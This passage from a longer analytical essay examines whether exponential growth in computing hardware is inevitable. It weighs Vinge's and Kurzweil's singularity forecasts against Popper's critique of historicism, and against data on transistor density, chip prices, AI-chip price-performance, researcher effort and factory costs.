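Kelly wrote about computing in general, but Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, had already made a stronger claim about machine intelligence. "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own," he wrote in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, and human history would then reach "a kind of singularity" (quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry). Fisher and Severini identify this article as the first published assertion that the singularity was inevitable. They note that Vinge was more certain of the event than of the process leading to it, which he said nobody could yet predict and did not consider important.

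In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that computer hardware had followed "an amazingly steady curve" for decades. Largely because of this trend, he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. By 2023, when that period ended, no machine had surpassed people in all areas.

The 1993 essay also contained an argument from competition, which Fisher and Severini point out was new. Superhuman machines would give such an advantage to whoever had them that people would stop at nothing to be first. This is a different kind of inevitability from Kurzweil's. It runs through human choices and treats them as predictable, because each competitor expects the others to go ahead. If it is correct, someone will always be trying to build such machines, but that doesn't mean they will succeed by a particular year, or that chips will improve at a particular rate while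 they try. Vinge himself kept the alternative open. In 2007, according to Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he gave a talk entitled *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*

Most historians of technology reject technological determinism and hold that political and social forces shape which machines people build, a view known as social construction. Paul Ceruzzi, a historian of computing, thought that Moore's law ought to trouble them. In *Moore's Law and Technological Determinism*, Ceruzzi (2005) suggested that on this subject the emperor of social construction might have no clothes. In a later post, IT History Society's *Moore's Law Again, and a (Possibly) Naked Emperor*, he wrote that he could find no trace of the enormous political and cultural changes since 1960 in the curve of chip density. He asked what was driving the curve if technical change depends on society.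 He added that he did not believe his own suggestion about the emperor and had meant to be provocative.

A smooth curve is poor evidence that society had no influence, though the argument was a good provocation. If governments and customers pay steadily for better chips, that steady support can itself produce a smooth curve. The student protests of the 1960s did not interrupt it, because they did not close the factories or drive away the buyers. In the post, Ceruzzi quotes the historian Thomas Misa's criticism of the 2005 article. Misa looks for a middle way between determinism and social construction. In a lecture summarised in the University of Minnesota's *Prof. Tom Misa at the Wilson Lecture Series*, he attributes the law's force to changes in the chip industry, three shifts in US federal policy and the industry's joint planning. He adds that the law looked unstoppable until about 2004,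 when chips began to run too hot.

The argument from the Depression and the wars has the same weakness, and the scale of the graph would also make even a five-year halt in progress hard to see. On Kurzweil's fitted curve, the computing power that $1,000 bought grew by more than 14 powers of ten over the twentieth century. If progress had stopped completely for five years in the 1930s, when by his figures the doubling time was about three years, computers would have ended up about a third as powerful as the trend implied. On a graph that covers 14 powers of ten, that is a dip of less than 4 percent of the height, and Kurzweil plotted only 49 machines, or one for every two years. The Second World War also affected which machines were built, since one of his examples was a codebreaking machine that existed only because of the war.

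### Can five technologies make a law?

Graeme Snooks, a systems theorist whom Fisher and Severini cite, has accused Kurzweil and others of "unscientific historicism". The charge goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper, who used "historicism" in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) to mean the belief that history follows laws of development that can be used to predict its future. He argued that people who believe this confuse laws with trends.

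Popper held that a law is universal. It applies wherever its conditions are met and rules something out, so a single counterexample can refute it. A statement that a trend exists is a historical statement about a particular time and place. Population growth, for example, may last for centuries and then reverse within a decade without violating any law, because it depends on conditions, such as the food supply, that can change. Popper accepted that trends exist and that scientists can explain them by laws together with the conditions that sustained them. But a prediction is justified only as far as there is reason to think those conditions will persist. He argued that historicists mistakenly treat trends as unconditional.

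His second objection was that testing a law of development requires more than one case, and the evolution of life on Earth, or of human society, has happened only once. A scientist who had only ever seen one caterpillar could not have predicted, from even the most careful measurements, that it would become a butterfly.

Kurzweil's five technologies belong to one history, so they supply less evidence than the number of machines suggests. For the growth to continue, another technology must take over in time whenever one runs out, and five technologies provide only four such handovers. Even if we generously assume that each was an independent trial and that all four succeeded, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a short run of successes, puts the chance of success next time at (4 + 1) / (4 + 2), or five in six. The chance that the next two handovers both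 succeed is five in seven. A forecaster could reasonably use those odds, but a two-in-seven chance of failure is too high for a law of nature.

The count of four handovers depends on how one divides the technologies. A relay is an electromechanical device, and an integrated circuit consists of transistors. Merging those pairs would leave three technologies and two handovers, and the rule would then give a three in four probability of another handover. The estimate also does not correct for selection, since Kurzweil chose computing because it had kept improving.

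A change of technology that someone predicted in advance would be a real test of Kurzweil's law. His deadline for the end of Moore's law passed in 2019, but nearly all computing still runs on integrated circuits, the fifth technology, so the change to a sixth hasn't yet tested his law. Engineers discuss candidates such as stacking transistors in layers, but Kurzweil gave no rule for deciding whether these would count as a new technology or a better version of the fifth.

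The forecasters can answer some of Popper's objections. He also argued that nobody can scientifically predict the future growth of knowledge, because predicting a discovery in detail would require having already made it. Kurzweil and Kelly can reply that they predict only how fast a quantity will grow, not the discoveries behind it, just as an insurer can estimate next year's deaths without knowing who will die. The answer is fair, but an insurer has records of millions of lives and can check whether the conditions behind them have changed. Kurzweil also explains the trend as feedback from better tools and greater investment, which is the kind of explanation Popper asked for. But if that explanation is right, the growth is conditional, because it depends on whether the tools keep helping enough, the investment continues and the next technology is physically possible.

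### How much inevitability does a date require?

People who call the growth inevitable may be making claims of very different strength. The strongest is that the growth is a law of nature and would continue at its own rate whatever people did. Kurzweil came closest to this claim when he wrote of destiny. Kelly's evidence refutes it, since companies and governments changed the rate several times, as did Moore's industry. Mody quotes the historian David Brock, who wrote that Moore's law "has not and will not happen of its own accord". If the market for microprocessors disappeared, firms would have neither the money nor the reason to continue.

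Kelly's considered view is the more modest claim that computing has a strong tendency to improve exponentially, because shrinking a circuit brings so many advantages at once that almost any society able to do it will. This may well be true of the decades in which shrinking worked, and it helps explain why so many competing companies kept moving in the same direction. But it does not specify the doubling time, and Kelly himself expected the tendency to end for any particular technology.

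The third possibility is a conditional forecast that computing power will go on doubling at about the recent rate if spending, demand and technical opportunity continue much as they have. Of the three claims, only this one both fits the evidence and gives a doubling time. It is consistent with Mody's comparison of Moore's law to economic laws. Supply and demand depend on what people do, but no individual can change them much, and he thinks the same is true of Moore's law. Even the head of a chip company feels bound by it, believing that suppliers and competitors are bound too. That would explain why a trend can seem like a fact of nature to the people who create it. Bostrom also stated his expectations conditionally. Fisher and Severini report that he said a "posthuman" future depended on technological trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible, and that he thought both were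 likely but not guaranteed.

A conditional forecast need not be more pessimistic than a deterministic one. An article from the Hoover Institution considers what will happen when manufacturers can no longer make transistors smaller. If the determinists are right, people can only wait for a new source of technological change. If incentives matter, as economists believe, demand for computing will encourage researchers to look for other ways to improve it, and the digital revolution may continue long after Moore's law ends.

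## Has computing hardware improved at one steady rate?

A forecaster who extends the recent rate of improvement first has to establish what that rate is. In 2002 and 2003, Tuomi and Kurzweil looked at much the same Intel chips and disagreed about whether the trend existed.

### Three doubling times or one

Tuomi plotted the number of transistors in Intel's microprocessors, from the first one in 1971 to those of the late 1990s, and fitted separate trends to successive periods. In the first decade the number doubled about every 22 months, though very irregularly. After Intel introduced the 80386 family, the doubling time was closer to 33 months, and across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II it was about 54 months. He concluded that Moore's law "never was valid". Kurzweil replied in 2003 that the number of transistors had doubled 13 times in 26 years, which matches a two-year doubling time,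 and that the price of a transistor had halved every 1.6 years.

Tuomi's own endpoints support the two-year figure. Intel's first processor had 2,250 transistors and the Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million, which makes 14.2 doublings in 29 years. Growth was slow for some periods in between, but later jumps in the count made up for them. For example, in June 1998 Intel introduced a 300-megahertz Celeron processor with 7.5 million transistors, and a couple of months later it released a version with 19 million. All the added transistors were for cache memory, a small, fast store for data that the processor is likely to need again. Memory cells count as components under Moore's definition, but they are a poor guide to how much more work a processor can do.

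The measured rate also depends on the date assigned to each chip. Tuomi describes a rise from 275,000 transistors on the 80386 in 1988 to 1.4 million on a version of the 80486 at the end of 1992, or one doubling in a little under two years. But Intel had launched the first 80386, with the same number of transistors, in 1985. Counted from then, each doubling took about three years. For memory chips, the possible dates are even further apart. Manufacturers were selling a 16-kilobit chip in 1976, but Tuomi suggests dating it to 1983 if one goes by the volume shipped. Someone who dated early chips by their peak sales and later ones by their first demonstration would get a much steeper curve. Tuomi complains that most graphs of Moore's law don't specify which date they use.

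Tuomi was right to criticize the popular 18-month version of Moore's law. Starting from 2,250 transistors in 1971, it predicts a chip with about 1.5 billion in 2000. The two-year version predicts about 52 million, which is close to the actual number. Kurzweil defended the two-year rate, so his reply did not answer this criticism. Memory chips, however, did improve at the 18-month rate. In *Measuring Moore's Law*, Flamm (2021), an economist at the University of Texas, notes that from the mid-1970s manufacturers introduced a new generation of DRAM, the main memory chip in computers, every three years, and that each generation stored four times as many bits as the last. That is equivalent to doubling every 18 months.

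The disagreement about prices owes something to an arithmetic mistake. Tuomi collected economists' estimates of quality-adjusted prices, which track the cost of a computer of constant capability. For desktop computers these prices fell by about 18 percent a year from 1976 to 1989, 34 percent a year from 1989 to 1994 and 41 percent a year from 1994 to 1999. He converted the three rates into halving times of about 50, 28 and 24 months, and concluded that the evidence did not support a halving every 18 months. But a price that falls by a fraction r each year halves in

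ln 2 ÷ −ln(1 − r) years,

which gives 42, 20 and 16 months. Tuomi's figures are the doubling times of something that *grows* by 18, 34 or 41 percent a year. After a 41 percent price cut, a dollar buys 69 percent more. On the corrected figures, desktop computers in the late 1990s got cheaper faster than even the popular law required. This does not settle the matter, because Tuomi also cites an estimate by the economist Ariel Pakes that prices fell by only 17 percent a year between 1995 and 2000, which means a halving time of 45 months. Economists using different methods disagreed by a factor of almost three about the same machines in roughly the same years.

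Kurzweil's figure of 1.6 years corresponds to a price fall of 35 percent a year. Tuomi reports the same average for a related measure, the quality-adjusted prices of microprocessors, between 1985 and 1996. But those prices fell 12 percent in 1988, a rate at which they would take more than five years to halve, and 66 percent in 1995, a rate at which they would halve in about eight months. Kurzweil's average was sound, and Tuomi was right that the changes from year to year did not follow it. The average matters more than the yearly variations for a forecast decades ahead, provided that the variations cancel out. One part of the trend stopped in the years after their exchange.

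### The end of faster transistors

Until the early 2000s, smaller transistors were also faster. Under Dennard scaling, a rule named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard, making a transistor 30 percent smaller in each direction cuts its area by about half, since 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The transistor switches in 30 percent less time, so the processor's clock, which sets how many steps it takes per second, can run about 40 percent faster. Each transistor also needs only half the power, so the power per unit of area stays the same and the chip runs no hotter.

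The saving in power depends on the voltage. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (the charge needed to raise its voltage by one volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. Shrinking the transistor reduces C to 0.7 of its old value, and Dennard's rule reduces V by the same factor while f rises by a factor of 1.43. Power therefore falls to 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43, or 0.49, of its old value. But transistors designed for very low voltages leak current even when they are off, and by the early 2000s engineers could not lower the voltage much further. If V stays the same, power is 0.7 × 1 × 1.43, or about 1, times its old value. Each transistor then uses as much power as before in half the area, so the heat from each square millimetre doubles.

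Clock speeds stopped rising around 2003 or 2004. Flamm reports that Intel shipped nothing faster than 4 gigahertz for well over a decade, and that IBM's mainframe processors peaked at 5.5 gigahertz in 2012, with advanced cooling, before later models returned to lower clock speeds. A forecaster in 2000 who treated clock speed as part of Moore's law would have been badly wrong within five years, even though transistors kept shrinking on schedule.

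Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. This helps only if programmers can divide the work among them. By Amdahl's law, a standard result in computer design, a program runs

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/n)

times as fast on n cores as on one, where p is the share of the work that the cores can do side by side. If p is 90 percent, eight cores make the program 4.7 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. Heat limited the cores too. Even at a constant clock speed, a shrink without lower voltage raises the power used per unit of area by about 40 percent. Researchers whom Flamm cites projected that by 2018 a chip might have to leave half its cores switched off to avoid overheating, a problem they named "dark silicon".

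Flamm measured the effect on performance with standard speed tests published by SPEC, an industry body. On tests that run one task at a time and mostly handle whole numbers, Intel's desktop processors improved by 58 percent a year from 1995 to 2000, 33 percent a year from 2000 to 2004, and 17 percent a year from 2005 to 2016. At those rates, performance doubled every 18 months in the first period, every 2.4 years in the second, and every 4.4 years in the third. House's figure of 18 months was accurate for Intel's processors for about five years, while Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil were writing their forecasts.

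The slowdown looks smaller on tests that give more weight to extra cores. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, found that performance grew by 60 percent a year in the 1990s, 41 percent from 2000 to 2004, and 29 percent from 2004 to 2013. At the last rate, performance still doubles every 2.7 years. Progress after 2004 was therefore much faster for users with many separate tasks than for those with a single task that could not be divided, but it was slower for both than in the 1990s.

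### Did prices stop falling, or did the index?

Price-performance can keep improving at the same rate even when progress in speed slows, because chips can also get cheaper. But according to the US government's price index for microprocessors, prices had almost stopped falling by early 2015. Flamm calculates that the index fell by about 50 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, 11 percent a year from 2007 to 2011, and 3 percent a year from 2011 to early 2015. At 3 percent a year, prices would take 23 years to halve.

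Byrne and colleagues suspected that the price index was flawed. Its *matched-model* method compares the price of the same chip at two dates and averages the changes over many chips. This works if a manufacturer cuts the price of old chips when it brings out better ones. In 2000 and 2001 Intel cut the list price of every desktop processor within a year of launching it. It did so for only about 60 percent of the chips launched between 2004 and 2009, and about 20 percent of later ones. If a $300 chip keeps its price when a chip that is 30 percent faster goes on sale, also at $300, the matched-model index does not move, although a dollar now buys 30 percent more performance.

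Byrne and colleagues therefore used a *hedonic* index. They estimated statistically how a chip's price varies with its quality, and then how the price of a given quality changed over time. They measured quality by SPEC performance and used only prices from early in a chip's life, before list prices could become outdated. Between 2009 and 2013, their preferred index fell by 42 percent a year, a rate that halves the price in 15 months. The official index fell by 6 percent a year, a rate that takes 11 years to halve it.

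Flamm thought the 42 percent was probably a statistical artefact. A chip's price depends on its manufacturing cost as well as its speed, and a larger memory cache or an extra feature raises that cost. Researchers who control only for speed may therefore mistake changes in these other characteristics for a change in the price of chips of the same quality. Flamm demonstrated this with an invented market in which every chip became $10 cheaper. A regression that included the characteristics correctly estimated the $10 fall, but one that included only speed and time estimated a fall of $75. In his own hedonic index, which accounts for the number of cores, cache size, power use and other features, price declines slowed sharply from 2004 to 2006, sped up somewhat, and slowed markedly again from 2010.

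His simulation proves that the error can happen, but not how large it was in Intel's case, since he chose the numbers. Byrne and colleagues also object to his method. When they controlled for technical features instead of performance, their own index slowed much as his did. They thought this was because features such as clock speed no longer captured what made new chips better. Both sides relied largely on Intel's list prices, because Intel does not publish what its customers pay for each chip.

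Simpler figures from Byrne and colleagues allow a rough check. The average list price of newly launched chips fell by 11 percent a year from 2000 to 2013, and performance grew by 29 percent a year from 2004. Together, these rates imply that the price of a given level of performance fell by 31 percent a year (0.89 ÷ 1.29 = 0.69). With Flamm's figure of 17 percent growth on single tasks, the fall is 24 percent. These calculations mix periods and ignore changes in the kinds of chip that Intel launched, but they make the estimates of 6 percent and 42 percent both look extreme. The official index probably exaggerated the slowdown, but prices probably did fall more slowly than in the late 1990s.

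Price declines also slowed elsewhere in the industry. The price of foundry wafers, the finished silicon discs that contract manufacturers sell to chip designers, fell by 16 percent in 2005 and by 8 percent in 2010. Korean export prices for DRAM fell by 38 percent a year between 2005 and 2011, then rose by about 2 percent a year until 2016. Newswise's *New study suggests that rapid innovation in semiconductors provides hope* quotes Sichel and his co-authors on a puzzle in their result: if processors were still getting cheaper so fast, why weren't computers? They suspected that the official price index for computers might be faulty too.

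The 1990s may be a misleading standard. Aizcorbe (2002) found in a Federal Reserve study, *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?*, that Intel's markups over cost shrank substantially in that period, so part of the fall in prices came from lower profit margins. A company can give up a profit margin only once, so forecasters who extend that part of the trend are projecting a decline that cannot continue.

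### What a transistor costs to make

Flamm breaks the manufacturing cost of a transistor into two factors:

cost per transistor = cost of processing a square millimetre of silicon × area per transistor.

Each new generation of manufacturing technology was supposed to halve the area of a transistor. For decades the cost of processing a given area of wafer rose only slowly, because manufacturers occasionally moved to larger wafers, which let them make more chips at once. Cost per transistor would fall by 21 percent a year with a new generation every three years, as was usual until the mid-1990s, and by almost 30 percent a year with one every two years.

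Both factors became less favourable after 2002. According to figures Intel showed investors in 2015, the area per transistor shrank by 38 percent per generation instead of 50 between 2002 and 2012, while the cost of processing rose by 5 to 8 percent a year. In the next generation, which arrived in 2014, the area fell by more than half, but the cost of processing rose by 14 percent a year. The industry had expected to move to 450-millimetre wafers in about 2012, but never did. Intel's cost per transistor still fell to about a ninth of its 2002 level by 2014, halving every 3.8 years. Flamm finds it odd that the area shrank by exactly the same percentage in five successive generations, and suspects that Intel reported a long-run trend instead of actual averages.

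From about 2012, several companies that design chips and pay others to make them, including Nvidia and AMD, complained that the cost of a transistor was falling more slowly than before or had stopped falling. Nvidia and AMD both skipped a generation of graphics chips and waited five years for the next. Their account differs from Intel's partly because the two sides counted different costs. Flamm cites an industry estimate that designing an advanced chip cost less than $30 million in 2004 and about $270 million in 2014, and Intel's figures probably leave out costs of this kind. At the 2014 estimate, design adds about $2.70 to the cost of each chip for a company that sells a hundred million, and about $270 for one that sells a million.

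The regular two-year rhythm ended in 2014. Intel's next generation, called 10-nanometre, took about five years. Generation names no longer correspond to any dimension of a transistor, so transistor density is a better guide. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began volume production of its 2-nanometre generation at the end of 2025. It advertises that a chip with a typical mix of circuits is more than 15 percent denser than in the previous generation. At 15 percent every two to three years, density would take 10 to 15 years to double. By comparison, Byrne and colleagues calculate that the area of a chip component shrank about 400,000-fold between 1969 and 2014, halving every 2.4 years.

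### The price-performance of AI chips

Chips for AI have improved much faster than transistor density alone would allow. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI hardware, divides the total computing performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers spent on them. Its *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth in performance per dollar at 49 percent a year since 2023, after inflation, which means a doubling every 1.7 years.

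That figure comes from only three years of data, and Epoch AI puts the 90 percent confidence interval for the doubling time at 1.4 to 2.3 years. Within those years, performance per dollar rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. A trend fitted in June 2024 would have shown a doubling time of about 12 years.

Epoch AI makes a longer comparison, between Nvidia's P100 of 2016 and its GB300 of 2025. In constant dollars the newer chip costs about 5.5 times as much but has roughly 200 times the performance, so performance per dollar rose about 37 times, again doubling every 1.7 years. By Nvidia's specifications the P100 has 15.3 billion transistors and the newer processor 208 billion, or 13.6 times as many. The price per transistor therefore fell by a factor of only about 2.5 in nine years, halving about every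 seven years. The remaining factor of 15 came from getting more work out of each transistor, mostly by devoting more of the chip to the low-precision multiplications that neural networks need. Programs that do not consist largely of such multiplications gain little from this change. Moore warned in 1975 that this kind of cleverness would run out.

Even the transistor count depends on how one defines a chip, a definition Tuomi would have questioned. Nvidia's processor with 208 billion transistors consists of two pieces of silicon joined so closely that they work as one. The number of transistors per chip has doubled about every 2.4 years since 2016 if the pair counts as one chip, or about every 3.3 years if it counts as two.

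Epoch AI multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each, so a designer cannot double the score merely by halving the precision. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts only 32-bit operations, which keeps the comparison consistent over time but misses what newer chips gain from faster, less precise formats. Neither measure includes better software. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks fell five- to tenfold a year for frontier models. At that rate a dollar buys twice as much in four or five months, but the rate describes AI systems rather than chips, so a hardware forecast can't use it as a doubling time.

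The table collects the main rates as doubling times, or halving times for prices and costs.

| Measure | Period | Years to double or halve | Data from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per Intel processor, first to last | 1971–2000 | 2.0 | Tuomi |
| The same, trends fitted to successive periods | 1970s to late 1990s | 1.8, then 2.8, then 4.5 | Tuomi |
| Area of a chip component | 1969–2014 | 2.4 | Byrne and colleagues |
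| DRAM prices | 1974–1980 | 1.1 | Flamm |
| | 1985–1990 | 2.4 | Flamm |
| | 1990–1995 | 3.6 | Flamm |
| | 1995–1999 | 1.1 | Flamm |
| Intel desktop processors, speed on single tasks | 1995–2000 | 1.5 | Flamm |
| | 2000–2004 | 2.4 | Flamm |
| | 2005–2016 | 4.4 | Flamm |
| Intel's manufacturing cost per transistor | 2002–2014 | 3.8 | Flamm |
| Microprocessor prices, official index | 2009–2013 | 11 | Byrne and colleagues |
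| Microprocessor prices, hedonic index | 2009–2013 | 1.3 | Byrne and colleagues |
| AI-chip performance per dollar | 2023–2025 | 1.7 | Epoch AI |

The DRAM rows show that a slowdown can reverse. Flamm attributes the slow price declines from 1985 to 1995 largely to US and European trade disputes with Asian manufacturers. Prices then fell as fast as they had in the 1970s. A forecaster who assumed in 1995 that the slow rate would continue would have been as wrong as one who assumed in 2000 that the fast rate would.

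Memory has since become more expensive again. Manufacturers could not keep up with demand from AI data centres, and Reuters reported that Samsung raised the price of one 32-gigabyte memory module from $149 in September 2025 to $239 in November, an increase of 60 percent. Epoch AI's series ends in 2025 and uses one representative price for most chips, so it would not show this jump. If memory makes up a quarter of a machine's cost, for example, a one-time increase of 60 percent makes the machine 15 percent more expensive and delays the trend by about four months at Epoch AI's rate.

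### What $1,000 buys

Anyone can check Kurzweil's forecasts because they give a price, an amount of computing and a date. In 2001 he predicted that around 2023, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his figure for one human brain. AI chips are a fair test of this prediction because he assumed specialised circuits of that kind.

By Epoch AI's figures, $1,000 spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ bit-operations per second. Dividing by 16 gives about 9 × 10¹³ calculations per second on 16-bit numbers. That is about 1/230 of Kurzweil's figure, almost three years after his date. Closing the gap would take nearly eight more doublings, or 13 years at 1.7 years each.

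More generous assumptions narrow the gap but don't close it. If Kurzweil meant 2001 dollars, his $1,000 is worth about $1,800 now, and the factor falls to about 125. He did not say how precise a calculation had to be, and counting 8-bit operations would halve the factor. The most cost-effective chip in Epoch AI's data is a Google processor, which Epoch prices at roughly what Google pays to have it made. It offers about two and a half times as much computing per dollar as the average. With all three adjustments, a factor of about 25 remains. The figures also understate the gap, because the prices cover only the chips, not the rest of the computer, and the performance figures are theoretical peaks that real programs seldom reach.

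Kurzweil's forecast was wrong about the growth rate as well as the level. On his curve, the doubling time should have fallen to 11 months by 2023. Epoch AI estimates about 20 months, and even the lower end of its confidence interval is about 17. The rapid gains after mid-2024 came close to his rate, but they followed a year and a half in which price-performance hardly changed.

Kurzweil's forecasts were more accurate when he didn't attach a price. The introduction to his *Understanding the Accelerating Rate of Change* (2003) reports a forecast from his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, that computers would exceed the human brain's computing power by 2020. The Chinese supercomputer Tianhe-2 passed 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second in 2013, but it cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Kurzweil's forecasts for the following decades depended on how much computing power ordinary sums would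 buy.

Moravec's forecast of what $1,000 would buy was much closer. He expected it to buy 10¹⁴ instructions per second in the 2020s, and at the end of 2025 it bought about 9 × 10¹³ 16-bit operations per second on AI chips. The match is only a loose one, since an instruction on a general-purpose computer can do much more than one multiplication on an AI chip. Starting from his figure of a million instructions per second for $1,000 in 1990, price-performance doubled on average about every 16 months, within the range of 12 to 18 months that his date required. However, that average depends on switching from general-purpose processors to AI chips partway through the period.

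## Does the trend run by itself, or does it depend on money and effort?

Moravec's forecast of how much computing power $1,000 would buy came out roughly right. Hardware may have improved at its own pace, or people may have supplied whatever money and work the pace required. Both explanations fit the past, but only under the first would the trend continue if spending stopped growing. If each doubling takes more effort than the last, the trend depends on that effort, and anyone who projects it decades ahead is also assuming that research budgets will keep growing.

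### A schedule for the whole industry

"Moore's law is really about economics," Moore wrote in 2005, as quoted by Kelly in The Technium. Mead, who had named the law, put more weight on belief. He told the *American Spectator* in 2001, in an interview excerpted in *Carver Mead on Human Potential*, that the law was about "what you're allowed to believe", because people limit themselves to what they think is possible. Mead had spent years showing Moore's latest plots to companies, academics and the military. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* recounts that Mead also showed that transistors work better when they shrink, at a time when most people assumed the opposite.

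Keeping to Moore's law also took coordination between companies, which belief in the trend doesn't explain. A new generation of chips needs new machines, new chemicals and new masks (the stencils through which light prints a circuit), and different companies make them. A supplier that is two years early has no customers, and a late one delays everyone else. In the 1990s the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, began publishing a technology roadmap that set out what each generation would require and when. Schaller noted in IEEE Spectrum that the roadmap was based on the assumption that Moore's law would hold for the next decade and a half.

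Kelly quotes people who worked to this schedule. Raj Gupta, who ran the materials company Rohm and Haas, said suppliers learned from the roadmap what performance the industry needed and by when. Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T Bell Laboratories said managers' attitude was that a researcher and 999 colleagues would be fired unless they doubled the performance of the company's microprocessors in the next 18 months. The historian David Brock concluded that the roadmap had turned Moore's law from a prediction into a self-fulfilling prophecy.

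The planning was national at first and later international. According to *Dominance of the Digital (1990–2016)* (Misa, 2019), the roadmaps gave the exact dimensions of future chips, and companies aimed for exactly the same targets as their competitors. This helps explain why the curve was so smooth. If every company plans for the same improvement in the same year, the industry will tend to deliver it that year.

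The roadmap cannot explain why the trend began, because the number of components had been doubling since 1959 and some of Kelly's other curves started before anyone had noticed them. A plan also could not guarantee success, as the planned move to 450-millimetre wafers never happened and Intel's 10-nanometre generation came late. A shared schedule makes progress more regular if that progress is physically possible and somebody can pay for it.

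Companies could also choose a different schedule, as IBM did when it raised its target for disk density. Kelly explains that IBM owned the patents on hard disks, so the slower rate was enough to keep its profit margins high until rivals began improving faster. Kryder guessed that a company could double the growth rate of disk density for less than twice the research money. Chip makers likewise moved from a three-year to a two-year cycle, which Moore said they did to get ahead of the competition. If each generation doubles the density of transistors, this raises growth from 26 to 41 percent a year.

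### Eighteen times as many researchers

Kryder was guessing about the cost of going faster. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured what it cost chip makers merely to keep the same pace. They start from an identity that many economic models use:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

For chips, research productivity is the growth rate of transistor density divided by the effective number of researchers. That number is research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers, so it also counts money spent on equipment as an equivalent number of people. If growth stays constant while the number of researchers rises, each researcher contributes less to it.

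"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Spread evenly from 1971 to 2014, that increase means the number of researchers doubled about every ten years, so each two-year doubling of density needed about 14 percent more researchers than the one before.

These figures allow a rough estimate of what would have happened if the industry had never hired more researchers. The estimate assumes that the difficulty of each doubling depends on how dense chips already are, and that half as many people take twice as long. The first doubling would still have taken two years, but each later one would have taken 14 percent longer than the one before. In 43 years the industry would have completed ten doublings instead of 21, and the eleventh would have taken almost eight years. Density would have grown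 about a thousandfold instead of about three-millionfold. This is only a model, and it ignores ways that researchers may help or hinder each other. But it shows that a trend can look like a straight line on a graph even when sustaining it takes more and more researchers.

According to the figures from Bloom and colleagues, each doubling would have taken longer than the last if effort had stayed constant, so chips would not have improved exponentially. This also counts against a thought experiment of Kelly's, in which the Soviet Union won the Cold War and microelectronics developed under a planned economy. Kelly thought progress might be slower there, but that Soviet scientists would still see chips "improving exponentially as constant linear effort is applied".

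Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment that gives the increase in researchers as 25-fold, objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings, chips are about 33 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. The next doubling will add as much density as all the previous ones together, so it is hardly surprising that it takes 25 times as many people as the first. *Must-Read* questions the assumption that constant effort should normally produce exponential growth. This is a fair criticism of how the economists describe their finding, but it does not help forecasters who count doublings, because they do treat exponential growth as normal and need to know how much effort each further doubling takes.

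If the pattern continued, twenty more doublings over the next forty years would require about 15 times as many researchers as the industry employs now. The world's workforce will not grow that much in that time, so the industry would have to draw people from other work or use machines to do much of the research.

### A $28 billion factory

Factories have become more expensive as well. *The real cost of sequencing* describes Rock's law, or Moore's second law, the observation that the cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995), Moore warned that continuing on the same slope "doesn't get any easier", and he expected financial realities to control the rate of technological progress.

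The Fab's *Logarithmic curves*, part of an online history of the industry, puts the cost of a factory at about $4 million in the early 1970s, $2 billion for the 130-nanometre generation of 2002, and $28 billion for the 2-nanometre generation of 2025. By these figures, the cost doubled about every three and a half years until 2002 and about every six years after that. The figures are rough, as The Fab also reports that Moore expected a new factory to cost over $2 billion in 1995 and about $3 billion by the end of the decade, more than its own figure for 2002. The current level is fairly certain, because Samsung and TSMC each have a 2026 project, one in South Korea and one in Arizona, budgeted at $25 billion to $30 billion.

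An expensive factory can still make cheap transistors if it makes enough of them. Suppose a company spreads the cost of a $28 billion factory over five years, or $5.6 billion a year. If the factory processes a million wafers a year, each wafer has to bring in $5,600 to cover the building and machines, before wages and materials. If customers want only half as many wafers, each has to bring in $11,200. The company will build the factory only if it expects enough demand, so anyone who forecasts cheaper transistors is also forecasting that enough people will buy them.

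By 2020 only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were still making the most advanced processors. This weakens Kelly's argument against the view that Moore's law is a self-fulfilling prophecy. He wrote that if everyone agreed the law was over, a single maverick could push ahead and restart the race. A factory would have cost that maverick about $4 million in the early 1970s and would cost $28 billion today. The maverick would now also need suppliers willing to develop the next generation of machines for one customer.

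### Does cost follow time or production?

Spending and density rose together, but that alone doesn't show how much density would have risen without the extra spending. One way to approach the question is to compare two rules for predicting a technology's cost.

Wright's law says that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles. Theodore Wright proposed it in 1936 for aircraft. If c is the cost of one unit and x is cumulative production, then

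c = B × x^(−w)

where B and w are constants. With w at 0.32, for example, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20 percent. Economists often explain this as learning by doing, with production standing in for all the effort that goes into a technology.

The alternative is a pure time trend, in which cost depends only on the date t:

c = c₀ × e^(−mt)

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, extend the name "Moore's law" from chips to any technology. They define the law with an equation that makes the deterministic assumption explicit, since cost depends on time and not on anything people can control, such as research. They therefore describe progress under the law as "inexorable".

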